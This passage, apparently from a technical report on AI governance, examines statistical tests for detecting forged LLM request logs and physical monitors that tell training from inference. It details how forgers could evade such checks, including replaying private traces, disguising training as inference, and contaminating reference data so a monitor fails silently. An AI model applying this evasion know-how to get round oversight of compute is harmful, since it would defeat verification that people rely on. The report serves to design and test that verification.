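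The KS test is also weak in the tails. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests*, explain that the largest gap often occurs near the center of a distribution, where the test is most sensitive. Suppose a generator reproduces the log-normal above, with a mean of 2,000 tokens, but shortens every prompt over 20,000 tokens to that length. This affects only 1.1% of prompts, so the KS distance between the two distributions is 0.011. With 10,000 requests on each side, the threshold is 0.019, so the test would usually miss the cut, even though prompts above 20,000 tokens contain 22% of all prompt tokens in the original. Counting those prompts would expose it, because the real sample would have about 110 and the synthetic sample would have none.

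A weighted KS test makes this kind of comparison automatically by dividing the gap between the two CDFs at each length by √(E(1 − E)), where E is the CDF of the combined samples. This gives small gaps in the tail more weight. The related Kuiper test adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest in the other. It suits quantities that wrap around, such as the hour of the day, but would help little here because the cut moves the CDF in only one direction.

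Ties also complicate the comparison, because token counts are whole numbers and templates make many of them equal. Dimitrova and colleagues handle ties with a permutation test. It pools the two samples, divides the pool into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way, and finds the share of divisions with a distance at least as large as the observed one. The two samples of five prompts in the first section had a distance of 0.4 and shared one length, 400 tokens. There are 252 ways to divide the ten prompts into two fives, and 204 of them (81%) give a distance of at least 0.4. Without the tie, the number would be 220 (87%).

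### Thresholds from genuine streams

All these calculations treat requests as independent, but turns in the same session have related lengths, and a large client may send similar requests all day. If this clustering leaves two logs with a tenth of the information that the same number of independent requests would provide, a test of average prompt length at a nominal 5% level would flag more than half of all pairs of real logs as different.

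*Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) measured a milder version of this problem in simulations. Standard tests that ignored the clusters rejected a true hypothesis up to 14.2% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A permutation test that accounted for the clusters did so at most 6.4% of the time.

Client concentration can make the loss of information extreme. Suppose every client always sends prompts of one length, and client i sends a share sᵢ of the requests. The log then contains as much information about the distribution of lengths as

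1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

independent requests. If 29 equal clients send 90% of the requests and thousands of small ones send the rest, as in Alibaba's cheapest general-purpose workload, the result is about 36, however many requests the log contains. The KS threshold for comparing two such services with different customers would be 0.32 instead of 0.0019. Two days of the same service share most of their clients, so they should differ much less.

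An inspector can avoid modeling all this by using whole days as the unit of comparison. Suppose the inspector has N genuine days and one suspect day:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of the N + 1 days.
2. For each day, average its distances to the other N.
3. Count how many days, including the suspect, have an average at least as large as the suspect's.
4. Divide that count by N + 1 to get the p-value, the chance that a genuine day would look at least this unusual.

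If the suspect day is more unusual than all N genuine days, its p-value is 1/(N + 1). A 5% test therefore needs at least 19 genuine days, even if each contains millions of requests. The genuine days must also be comparable to the suspect day. A Sunday should be compared with other Sundays, and genuine days from the previous year may differ because of drift.

The inspector can compare services by pooling their clients and repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups, keeping each client's requests together. This requires client identifiers, and it works poorly when a few clients send most of the requests, because the result then depends heavily on which groups those clients are assigned to.

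The published traces can establish little about LLM services in general because there are so few of them. Even if the 11 traces listed in the first section all counted as separate, comparable services, the lowest possible p-value for a twelfth would be 1/12, or about 8%, so a service more unusual than every published one would still pass at the 5% level. Earlier records from the same operator would provide more units for comparison, but the inspector would need a reason to trust them.

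### Comparing several properties together

Testing each property separately misses errors in how they combine. A kernel two-sample test compares whole items, such as pairs of prompt and output lengths. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is high when two items are similar. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

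MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are items from one stream, and y and y′ are items from the other. If the streams have the same distribution, items are as similar across streams as within them, and the result is zero.

Suppose half the requests in a real stream have a short prompt and a short output, written (0, 0), and the other half have a long prompt and a long output, (1, 1). In a synthetic stream, half the requests have a short prompt and a long output, (0, 1), and the other half have a long prompt and a short output, (1, 0). The two streams have the same distributions of prompt length and output length, so the KS distance is zero for both lengths. With the kernel e^(−d²/2), where d is the straight-line distance between two requests, the average similarity is 0.684 within either stream and 0.607 between them. MMD² is therefore about 0.15,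 and the MMD test can detect that the synthetic stream pairs the wrong lengths.

The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues point out that a degree-two polynomial kernel can't separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. With a Gaussian kernel, like the one in the example, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues also define a witness function, which subtracts an item's average similarity to one stream from its average similarity to the other. Plotting it would show which combinations of lengths are too common or too rare in the suspect stream.

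Computing the MMD for a million requests on each side takes about four trillion comparisons. Gretton and colleagues offer a faster version whose running time grows linearly with the number of requests, and *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) develops another approximation for large samples. The usual significance thresholds again assume independent requests, so an inspector should set the threshold by comparing whole days of real traffic with each other.

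The test can detect only differences in what each item contains. If each item is one request's input and output lengths, shuffling the requests does not change the result. Testing order requires each item to be a whole session or a window of time, described for example by its request counts per second. Longer windows capture more structure but leave fewer items to compare.

### Training a classifier to tell the streams apart

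A classifier can learn which differences matter, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a kernel. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of items from the two streams and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle the items and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the items set aside.
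5. Compare the accuracy with 50%, the result expected from guessing.

If the streams have the same distribution and the items are independent, accuracy on n held-out items has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). With 10,000 held-out items, the standard error is √(1/40,000) = 0.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 52% is then four standard errors above chance, which would happen by luck about three times in 100,000.

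Detecting such small differences reliably takes a large held-out set. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% would give a significant result at the 5% level about 99% of the time with 10,000 held-out items, but only about 35% with 1,000.

If a classifier can tell a suspect day from a genuine one with 52% accuracy, that is strong evidence that the two days differ, but the suspect day could still be genuine. Two genuine Mondays might be just as easy to tell apart, so an inspector should also train the same kind of classifier on pairs of genuine days. If it usually reaches 55% on those pairs, 52% for the suspect day is not evidence of forgery.

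All requests from a given client or day should go into either the training data or the held-out data. If one client's requests appear in both, the classifier can learn that prompts of exactly 1,200 tokens come from the first stream, and score well without learning anything about synthetic traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) warn in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that splitting network data without regard to time inflates results. Differences in recording can also mislead a classifier, for example if only one log includes reasoning tokens in its counts or has timestamps rounded to whole seconds.

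When each test item is a whole day, small differences are hard to establish. A classifier tested on 30 held-out days would need to classify at least 20 correctly, or 67%, for significance at the 5% level.

Accuracy also loses information when only a few items distinguish the streams. Suppose 1% of the items in a synthetic stream have a feature that no genuine item has, and the rest are indistinguishable. On 10,000 held-out items, half from each stream, the best classifier would have an accuracy of about 50.5%, one standard error above chance. But about 50 of those items would have the feature, all from the synthetic stream. If the streams were identical, the chance of all 50 coming from the synthetic one would be about one in 10¹⁵. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its accuracy, so a few very confident predictions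 count for more than thousands of guesses. The paper shows that this approximates a likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

Classifiers have done well in experiments with complex data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to distinguish categories of conference papers, and it detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of categories. For one pair with 149 test items, the quadratic-time MMD test succeeded in 88% of trials. But when the data had only one variable, the Kuiper test did slightly better than the neural network. A simple test may therefore be better when the inspector already knows which property to examine.

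The classifier's predictions also help explain a positive result, because the inspector can check what the most confidently labeled items have in common. A cluster of impossible session lengths would be much stronger evidence of a synthetic stream than a difference in how two companies round their timestamps.

### Checks within a stream

Some tests check whether the parts of a log are consistent with each other. Setting their thresholds still requires real traces, but these tests target known weaknesses of generators.

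One test measures the dispersion of arrival counts, corrected for volume, over windows from milliseconds to hours. A synthetic stream with independent Gamma-distributed gaps between requests lacks both simultaneous requests and long busy periods, and a test at a single window length would miss one or the other.

The order of prompt lengths within a session can expose a synthetic stream. In an ordinary conversation, each prompt is longer than the last. If a generator drew ten prompt lengths independently, the chance of that order would be 1 in 3.6 million. Some real agent software produces prompts that shrink far more often than others do, so the inspector should compare the share of prompts that are shorter than the one before with the share in real traffic from the same software.

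Another test is whether request rate and average prompt length change together, a link that whole-workload resampling mostly removes. An analyst can compute both for each time window in a log and compare their correlation with what would arise by chance. Estimating the chance level by shuffling individual windows would exaggerate the evidence, because neighboring windows resemble each other. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows a related problem with permutation tests for autocorrelation. If a series is uncorrelated but not independent, the test's false-alarm rate can be far from the intended one, however long the series.

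*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) studies a better method, which shifts one whole series in time against the other. The shift breaks the alignment between the two series but preserves the bursts and slow changes within each. An analyst could shift the prompt lengths by a random interval, wrap the end around to the beginning, and repeat this several hundred times. If few shifts give a correlation as strong as the original, the link is probably real. Shifting by whole days would keep the daily cycles aligned and test for a link beyond the one those cycles cause.

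### Looking for copies

None of these tests can identify a replay of a genuine trace, because the replay has every property of the original. Gretton and colleagues prove more generally that no test is guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size. In their example, someone collects m² genuine items and then draws a new sample of m from them at random, with replacement. For large m, there is a 61% chance that no item appears twice (the paper's figure of 63% is slightly too high). In that case, the new sample is exactly like one drawn directly from the genuine source. With m = 10,000, the pool would need 100 million items, and the Chutes trace has 60 times as many requests.

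Only a comparison with the pool can reveal such copying. An inspector can index the published traces by the prompt and output lengths of, say, every eight consecutive requests, then look for the same runs in the log. Suppose two unrelated requests have the same pair of lengths one time in 1,000. A log of a million requests and the Chutes trace of 6.12 billion have about 6 × 10¹⁵ pairs of starting points, so runs of five would match by accident about six times, while even one accidental match between runs of eight would be extremely unlikely.

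Scheduled jobs and templates produce long runs of identical requests, which make accidental matches between real traces more common. The inspector should therefore count the matches between genuine traces from different services and check whether the log being tested has more. The inspector should also compare the log with itself, in case one week repeats another.

Repeated items can also reveal that a log came from a small pool. If someone draws m items at random, with replacement, from a pool of N, about m²/(2N) pairs will be copies of the same item. A million requests drawn from the 35,600 requests in the Mooncake trace would contain about 14 million such pairs, compared with about 500 for a pool of a billion. The inspector would need enough detail about each request, such as hashed content, to tell copies from different requests that happen to match.

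The table shows how several tests would respond to altered versions of a genuine trace, assuming the original is bursty, contains sessions and has output lengths that depend on prompt lengths.

| Altered trace | KS test of each property | MMD on pairs of lengths | Dispersion at several scales | Session lengths | Search for copied runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output lengths shuffled | Misses | Detects | Misses | Detects | Detects, from prompt lengths |
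| Gaps shuffled, requests in order | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Requests drawn at random, with Poisson arrivals | Detects, from gaps | Misses | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Exact replay | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |

A search for copies works only for traces that the inspector holds. A company's private logs from an earlier year would match nothing.

### Running many tests

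Using many tests increases the chance of a false alarm. If an inspector runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a genuine log, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would run at 0.25%. For a KS test of independent requests, with a million on each side, this raises the threshold only from 0.0019 to 0.0026. But getting a p-value of 0.25% by ranking whole days would require at least 399 genuine days, more than the Chutes trace contains.

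Combining the tests into one score requires fewer genuine days. For each test, the inspector rescales the results from all days, including the suspect one, to a common mean and spread. Each day's combined score is its largest rescaled result, and the inspector ranks the days by that score. Because this is a single test, 19 genuine days are again enough for the 5% level. The inspector must fix the list of tests in advance, since adding tests until one fails would increase false alarms again.

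False alarms also accumulate across logs. Goldschmidt and Chudá give an example from network security, with one attack for every 100 harmless events. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events would raise 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it caught. If forged logs are rare, a test that wrongly flags 5% of genuine logs could flag far more genuine logs than forged ones.

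### Evidence from synthetic network traffic

Researchers have tested synthetic data more thoroughly for computer networks than for LLM services. In *Benchmarking the Benchmark*, Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021) compared three widely used synthetic datasets with traffic from two real networks, those of an Australian internet provider and a University of Queensland faculty. They removed known attacks and compared nine properties, including the duration and size of connections and the number of addresses that contacted each port.

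Within each real network, means and medians stayed close from day to day, so the chosen day was typical of its network. The five datasets were then compared by Wasserstein distance. Averaged over all nine properties, the two real networks were much closer to each other than to any of the synthetic datasets, even though they served different kinds of users and were recorded about two years apart.

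Of the three synthetic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 was the most similar to the real networks on average, and its connection sizes were close to theirs. An inspector who tested only connection size could have accepted it as real.

This result is encouraging for detection, but two real networks give only one real-to-real distance for each property, which is not enough to set a threshold. Five of the nine properties count addresses, ports or protocols, so a small test network could look unusual just because it is small. The synthetic traffic also came from laboratory networks built to test security software, and nobody had tried to make it pass as a particular company's traffic.

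Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed 89 datasets and emphasize that traffic patterns can vary so much between networks that normal behavior in one looks anomalous in another. They also find that laboratory traffic tends to oversimplify real conditions. Both findings probably apply to LLM services, whose published traces differ in almost every property.

*Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) tested a newer way to make synthetic traffic, using four language models to write records resembling a real Wi-Fi dataset, and measured the KS distance for each property. The paper identifies random properties of the radio signal as difficult for a language model to reproduce without information about their timing. An average over all properties could have hidden such errors, which is a reason to report each distance as well as a combined score.

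### Tests against a forger

No published study appears to have tested whether anyone can detect a forged LLM request stream, let alone one made by a forger who knows the tests. Xiang et al. and Zhang et al. relied on plots to compare their artificial streams with real traffic, so the false-alarm and detection rates that an inspector would need are unknown.

Experience in other fields suggests that tests become weaker once an opponent knows them. Goldschmidt and Chudá list adversaries as a basic difficulty of network security, since attackers change their traffic to avoid detection. Lopez-Paz and Oquab discuss generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates data, a second classifies data as real or generated, and the second's output is used to train the first. A classifier that can expose synthetic data can thus also help improve it. Detection rates would probably be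 lower against a determined forger than against ordinary generators built for benchmarking.

An experiment with the Chutes trace could measure how much forgers gain from knowing the tests. One group would receive part of the year and produce artificial days for the rest, with only half of its members knowing the tests. A second group would then try to identify the artificial days in an unlabeled mixture of real and artificial ones, at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. The gain would be the difference between how many artificial days the second group caught from each half.

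## What a realistic or unrealistic stream tells an inspector

The argument for using request statistics in verification has four steps:

1. Genuine serving has a recognizable statistical signature.
2. Forged streams lack it.
3. An odd stream is therefore forged.
4. A normal stream means that the chips serve users.

The statements about signatures are partly true, but the two conclusions don't follow from them.

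Real services share no single statistical signature. FineServe's marketplace traffic has no obvious daily cycle, Alibaba's DeepSeek-R1 requests are nearly Poisson over a few minutes, and Alibaba's business API trace has almost no multi-turn sessions. An inspector who expected every stream to look like a busy chatbot's would reject all three. An inspector can more easily recognize a particular service, by comparing the stream with the service's past records or with what the operator says about its customers. For example, if the operator describes a coding assistant, prompts should grow within sessions and mostly repeat earlier text.

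Careless forgeries lack many features of real request streams because ordinary generators don't produce them. But a replay of a private trace would have them all, and nobody has measured how often a forger who knows the tests would pass them.

### Inference that no outside user requested

A log can look odd because it accurately records odd work. Data centers do plenty of inference for which no outside user is waiting.

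| Work | Who wants the output | What to expect in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's batch job | The customer, some hours later | Many similar prompts at once |
| Evaluation of a model | The operator | The same test questions for each new version |
| Synthetic data | The operator's training team | A long, steady run of similar prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | The operator's training software | Groups of identical prompts, timed to suit the training |

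A customer's batch job is genuine demand, even if nobody reads the results until morning. Evaluations serve the operator but don't change the model, so an agreement that limits training would probably allow them. Synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning are harder to classify because their outputs are used in training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise the possibility that generating synthetic data could come to account for most of the cost of training, with updates to the model only a small part.

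Reinforcement learning has the best published measurements of how much training time goes to generation. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied training runs in which each step generates rollouts (the model's attempts at a task), scores them and then updates the model. Generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when responses were capped at 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with caps of 32,000 tokens or more. *BatchGen* (2026), a paper on batch inference, gives a lower range of 60–80%, which still means that such a run consists mostly of inference.

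Rollouts on reasoning tasks have unusual lengths. *ARC* (2026) reports outputs from 104 to 100,000 tokens in a typical step of one production run, with a median of 13,400, more than thirty times the average output on Chutes. A tenth of the outputs exceeded 69,400 tokens, and 1.3% hit the 100,000-token limit. Prompts can be short and similar in length, as *Moebius* (2026) found for mathematics problems. Lengths can also change quickly. In one run that He and colleagues describe, the mean response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

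The timing depends on the training software. In the simplest design, all rollouts for a step start together, and the model can't be updated until the longest one ends. *Moebius* used 18,432 requests over nine steps, or 2,048 per step. If all 2,048 arrived at once and every step took exactly ten minutes, the index of dispersion would be about 1,840 in one-minute windows but zero in ten-minute windows, because each ten-minute window would contain the same number of requests. The chips also run out of work unevenly. In the traces behind *BatchGen*, the last eight or fewer of 256 rollouts took 30–80% of the generation time.

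Other designs generate rollouts continuously, which removes these regular bursts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve production jobs in which engineers let in more rollouts when the training software was waiting for data and fewer when the software fell behind. The request rate therefore depended on how quickly the software could use the data, and there is no reason to expect it to follow working hours.

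Repetition is a better clue than timing. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a public service can't assume a particular request will recur, whereas training repeatedly uses the same tasks. He et al. usually generated 16 responses per prompt and say that a full run typically goes through its prompts 50 to 100 times, so each prompt would appear 800 to 1,600 times. An inspector with hashed content could easily see this, though a customer's test program might also repeat its prompts.

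Agent training is much harder to distinguish from serving. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) describes 73,659 agent requests in 1,058 sessions, or about 70 per session. The median prompt had 37,757 tokens and the median output 148. Real coding agents also send long prompts and receive short outputs; the median output in TraceLab was 214 tokens. An inspector who compared only lengths and session structure could easily mistake these rollouts for customer traffic.

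The tests might therefore flag an honest log full of evaluations as forged, or accept rollouts from a training run as user requests.

### How often an alarm is right

Even without such unusual work, most alarms could be false. Suppose a test detects 95% of forged logs and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and 1% of all logs are forged. Among 10,000 logs, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
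|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are right. An alarm still raises the probability of forgery from 1% to 16%, but five times out of six the inspector would be accusing an honest operator. If the inspector tested a fresh log every day, an honest data center would set off about 18 alarms a year.

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common forgery is. If 20% of logs were forged, 83% of alarms would be right. Nobody knows the true share of forged logs, and it would vary between operators. An inspector who already has a whistleblower's report should give an alarm more weight than an inspector screening every data center in a country.

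If the forgery rate is 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to be just below 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. A test that ranks whole days would need more than 100 comparable genuine days to reach that rate.

Genuine but unusual work makes the problem worse. Suppose that 10% of genuine logs contain a kind of work missing from the reference set, such as large evaluation runs, and that the test flags all of them. The overall false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to 14.5%, and only 6% of alarms are correct.

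A second test with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If both tests then raised an alarm, the probability of forgery would be 78%. But the errors of tests on the same log are often correlated, since a large evaluation run could distort the arrival times, lengths and session structure all at once. Asking account holders for their own records, or rerunning a sample of the prompts, would add more evidence than another statistic from the same log.

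A pass can also be weak evidence. In the table, it lowers the probability of forgery from 1% to 0.05%, assuming the test catches 95% of forgeries. But if the forger replays a private trace that the test flags no more often than any other genuine log, a pass leaves the probability at 1%.

### Work that the log leaves out

Suppose the inspector is certain that every request in the log is genuine. The chips could still have done something else as well.

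*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared work from checks for undeclared work. An inspector has to establish that the declared work happened as described and follows the rules, and also needs evidence that known data centers did nothing else and that no hidden ones exist. A request log is a declaration, so even a perfect test of it would reveal nothing about work the operator left out.

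A realistic daily rhythm leaves spare capacity for such work. The load on Azure's coding service peaked at 2.8 times its average. A data center with just enough chips for that peak would use 36% of its capacity on average, and far less at night. For the conversation service, which peaked at 1.7 times its average, it would use 59%. The chips not serving requests might be switched off or doing permitted work, but an inspector couldn't tell which from the request log.

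The inspector can compare the work in the log with what the chips could have done. Suppose a cluster can generate two million tokens per second on a given model, and the log accounts for 1.2 million. The operator needs to explain the other 40%. Estimates of capacity are rough, because speed depends on prompt lengths, caching and how many requests the server handles together, so there might be a good explanation for a moderate gap. But if the log accounted for only a tenth of capacity, the inspector would have reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

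Writing invented requests into a file takes almost no effort and could hide the fact that chips are training. If the inspector can confirm that the chips really processed the requests, the forger has to use computing time on them, and those chips can't update a model at the same time. Under an agreement that limits only training, running fake requests would mostly waste the operator's chips, unless the operator had a use for the outputs, as with synthetic data and rollouts. Evidence about who sent the requests matters most in those cases, because the computation itself is ordinary inference.

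### Fixing the record in advance

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to stop an operator from inventing a log afterward. Devices on every connection between the data center and the outside world would convert all the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector could pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would run the computation again and check the result without showing the inspector the text.

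Random checks would catch widespread misreporting quickly. If a share p of the records is false, k checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1%, 3,200 checks find misreporting 96% of the time, regardless of traffic volume. If misreporting is rarer, with p = 0.01%, the same number of checks would find it only 27% of the time.

Request statistics could help the inspector choose where to look. If false records made up 1% of the traffic in some odd-looking hours, 300 random checks within those hours would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The secure facility could also compute the statistics itself from a record the operator can no longer revise. Very fine timing might be lost, because the proposed device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Cankaya and colleagues use a 10-millisecond buffer in one example, which would blur requests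 that arrive in the same millisecond but preserve bursts that last for seconds.

A correctly recorded request may still be artificial. If the operator's own staff send prompts from another building, the device will hash them like any others, and the computation will match when the secure facility repeats it. The proposal doesn't address who is behind a request or what work an agreement should allow. The inspector would still need to check accounts, payments or customers, and even coordinated accounts can belong to a genuine customer.

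The device also can't detect computation that stays inside the building. It is meant to make it hard to get the results of secret work out, and Cankaya and colleagues say that detecting the work itself requires other measurements. Some results could still get out, because small variations in a model's answers could carry hidden information. In the paper's worst case, a fully busy cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the computation exactly would reduce this leakage. The design has no working prototype yet, and it depends on physical monitoring to rule out secret connections.

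### Classifying the work from outside the chip

An inspector could measure what the chips are doing instead of asking who sent the requests. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of training, inference and unrelated computing, using 17 language models. A classifier identified the type of work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because of the moment in each step when the chip updates the model.

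They then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one in 48–88% of samples, or at least 98% with an extra rule.

Gargiulo and Kulp prefer an outside probe to the chip's own readings because the operator's software reports those readings and could forge or replay them. An operator could forge or replay request logs in the same way.

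Reinforcement learning is also a problem for this method. He et al. use separate chips for generating rollouts and for updating the model. A probe on a rollout chip would measure inference, and a classifier would be right to label it that way, even though the chip was working for a training run. To detect the training, the inspector would have to probe the chips that do the updates or trace where the outputs went.

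Scher and Thiergart doubt that classification from outside measurements would work against a determined state. They expect that an operator could make training look like inference with a modest loss of efficiency, for example by training 20% more slowly, and they assume that a state would spend billions of dollars if necessary. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that the disguises they tried would reduce efficiency somewhat more, but a state could look for better ones.

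One alternative Scher and Thiergart favor is limiting communication between groups of chips to make large-scale training impractical. In their example, with groups of 128 chips, ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model requires each group to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second, while inference requires only about 85 kilobytes per second for the text. Training would still need far more bandwidth than inference even if other methods cut its traffic 10,000-fold. They suggest an illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes per second.

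At that speed, loading the model into a group would take about 75 days, so they would occasionally allow faster transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. The slow speed would also hinder reinforcement learning spread over many groups, because the rollout chips need a new version of the model after each step. It wouldn't hinder smaller runs inside one group, such as the 32-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained on 64 chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it also wouldn't stop anyone from producing synthetic data with a fixed model.

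Baker and colleagues rely more on checking declarations than on recognizing types of work. In one of their six approaches, secure chips would repeat parts of the declared work, while sensors in the data center would help estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done there. The other five use security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical approaches until researchers solve many open problems. Request statistics would fit best as one more check on a declaration, alongside measurements that cover all the chips.

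### A monitor that fails silently

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a more specific kind of classification. An inspector with temporary access to the code would confirm that the chips are doing permitted work and record their physical signature. Later, the inspector would check only whether new measurements match that signature.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on a single H200. The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idle time, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. A program learned what the current looked like during this work, without any examples of model training, then scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. Separate recordings of declared work set the alarm threshold, and an alarm began when three of five successive windows exceeded it.

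With good reference recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test with such recordings, it detected all 188 periods of training that alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds.

The detector raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle and less than half an hour was inference. Although no alarms occurred during inference, the period was so short that the true rate could still be as high as about six per hour. Kimpson also used only one chip and one small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

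The most useful result for anyone who tests request logs is that a faulty reference can make a monitor fail unnoticed. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. In another version, idle recordings helped set the threshold but were missing from the data that defined normal work. Idle time scored as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 periods, but it appeared to work perfectly because it raised no false alarms.

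Training during the reference recordings had a similar effect. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor no longer detected the hidden run that most resembled inference.

A reference set of request logs could fail in the same way. Suppose the inspector ranks a forged day against 19 supposedly genuine days from the same operator, but one of the 19 is an artificial day that looks even odder. The forged day's p-value is then at least 2/20 instead of 1/20, so the test doesn't flag it at the 5% level. Genuine days would also pass, so the inspector would have no sign that the reference set was bad.

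Kimpson recommends giving the monitor examples of known training to see whether it reacts. The working version flagged all of the undisguised training, while the version blinded by idle recordings flagged 0.17%. But an easy example can be misleading. After training contaminated the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training but missed the hidden run. An inspector of request logs could similarly mix in artificial days to test the detection method. These should be as close to real traffic as possible, because catching a constant-rate Poisson stream would prove little.

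The reference should also cover several recording sessions. In a rougher check, Kimpson found that references from a single session flagged an average of 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same session. Request streams change from day to day too, so one good week of records would be a poor standard for the following year.

Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor reacted to non-AI computing just as it did to training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. An inspector could treat an odd request log the same way.

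### Would bursty requests confuse a power meter?

Power meters for a whole building are easier to install than probes on every chip, but they mix the signals of many machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of large training runs, which alternate between heavy computing and communication about once per second. The method follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the windows without a main training run. The most effective disguise tested escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in a small experiment, training a model equally well with it took 93% more computing.

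The false-alarm rate depends on their model of inference, which they have not checked against measured power. The model represents decode as random fluctuations in power and adds a short pulse for each prompt. Prompts arrive as a Poisson process, once every 12.5 seconds on average. Real requests are often burstier, so they might cause more false alarms.

In the model used by Kimpson and colleagues, the power pulses from individual prompts probably matter little. Each prompt adds 15% of peak power for a tenth of a second. With the parameters they give, these pulses account for only about 0.1% of the variance in inference power, and a tenfold increase in the pulses' variance would raise that share to about 1%. They also deliberately made the simulated inference noisy by representing it as one server, since the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel.

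Real bursts could have a larger effect than the model accounts for. A burst also adds decode work until its answers finish, and it may reach many servers at once, in which case their fluctuations wouldn't cancel. Still, the detector compares each frequency with the typical level in the same 16 seconds, which should remove slow changes in load. Irregular bursts also spread their power over many frequencies, while the detector looks for a persistent rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.

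Regular requests are more likely to make inference look like training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference whose load rose and fell 0.9 times per second, and all three classifiers they tried labeled every sample as training. They warn that batch inference and servers that only do prefill could have a similar rhythm. A customer's program that sends a group of requests every second might also create one if it supplied much of the load. An hourly job would not, because its rhythm is far too slow.

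Kimpson and colleagues judge a whole day by combining the results from five-minute windows, and they assume that false alarms in different windows are independent. A program that kept up a steady rhythm for hours would produce many false alarms in a row, which could add up to a false accusation for the day. Researchers could measure this effect by running the simulation with arrival times from a real trace with millisecond timestamps, such as FineServe's, and letting decode power rise and fall with the number of requests in progress.
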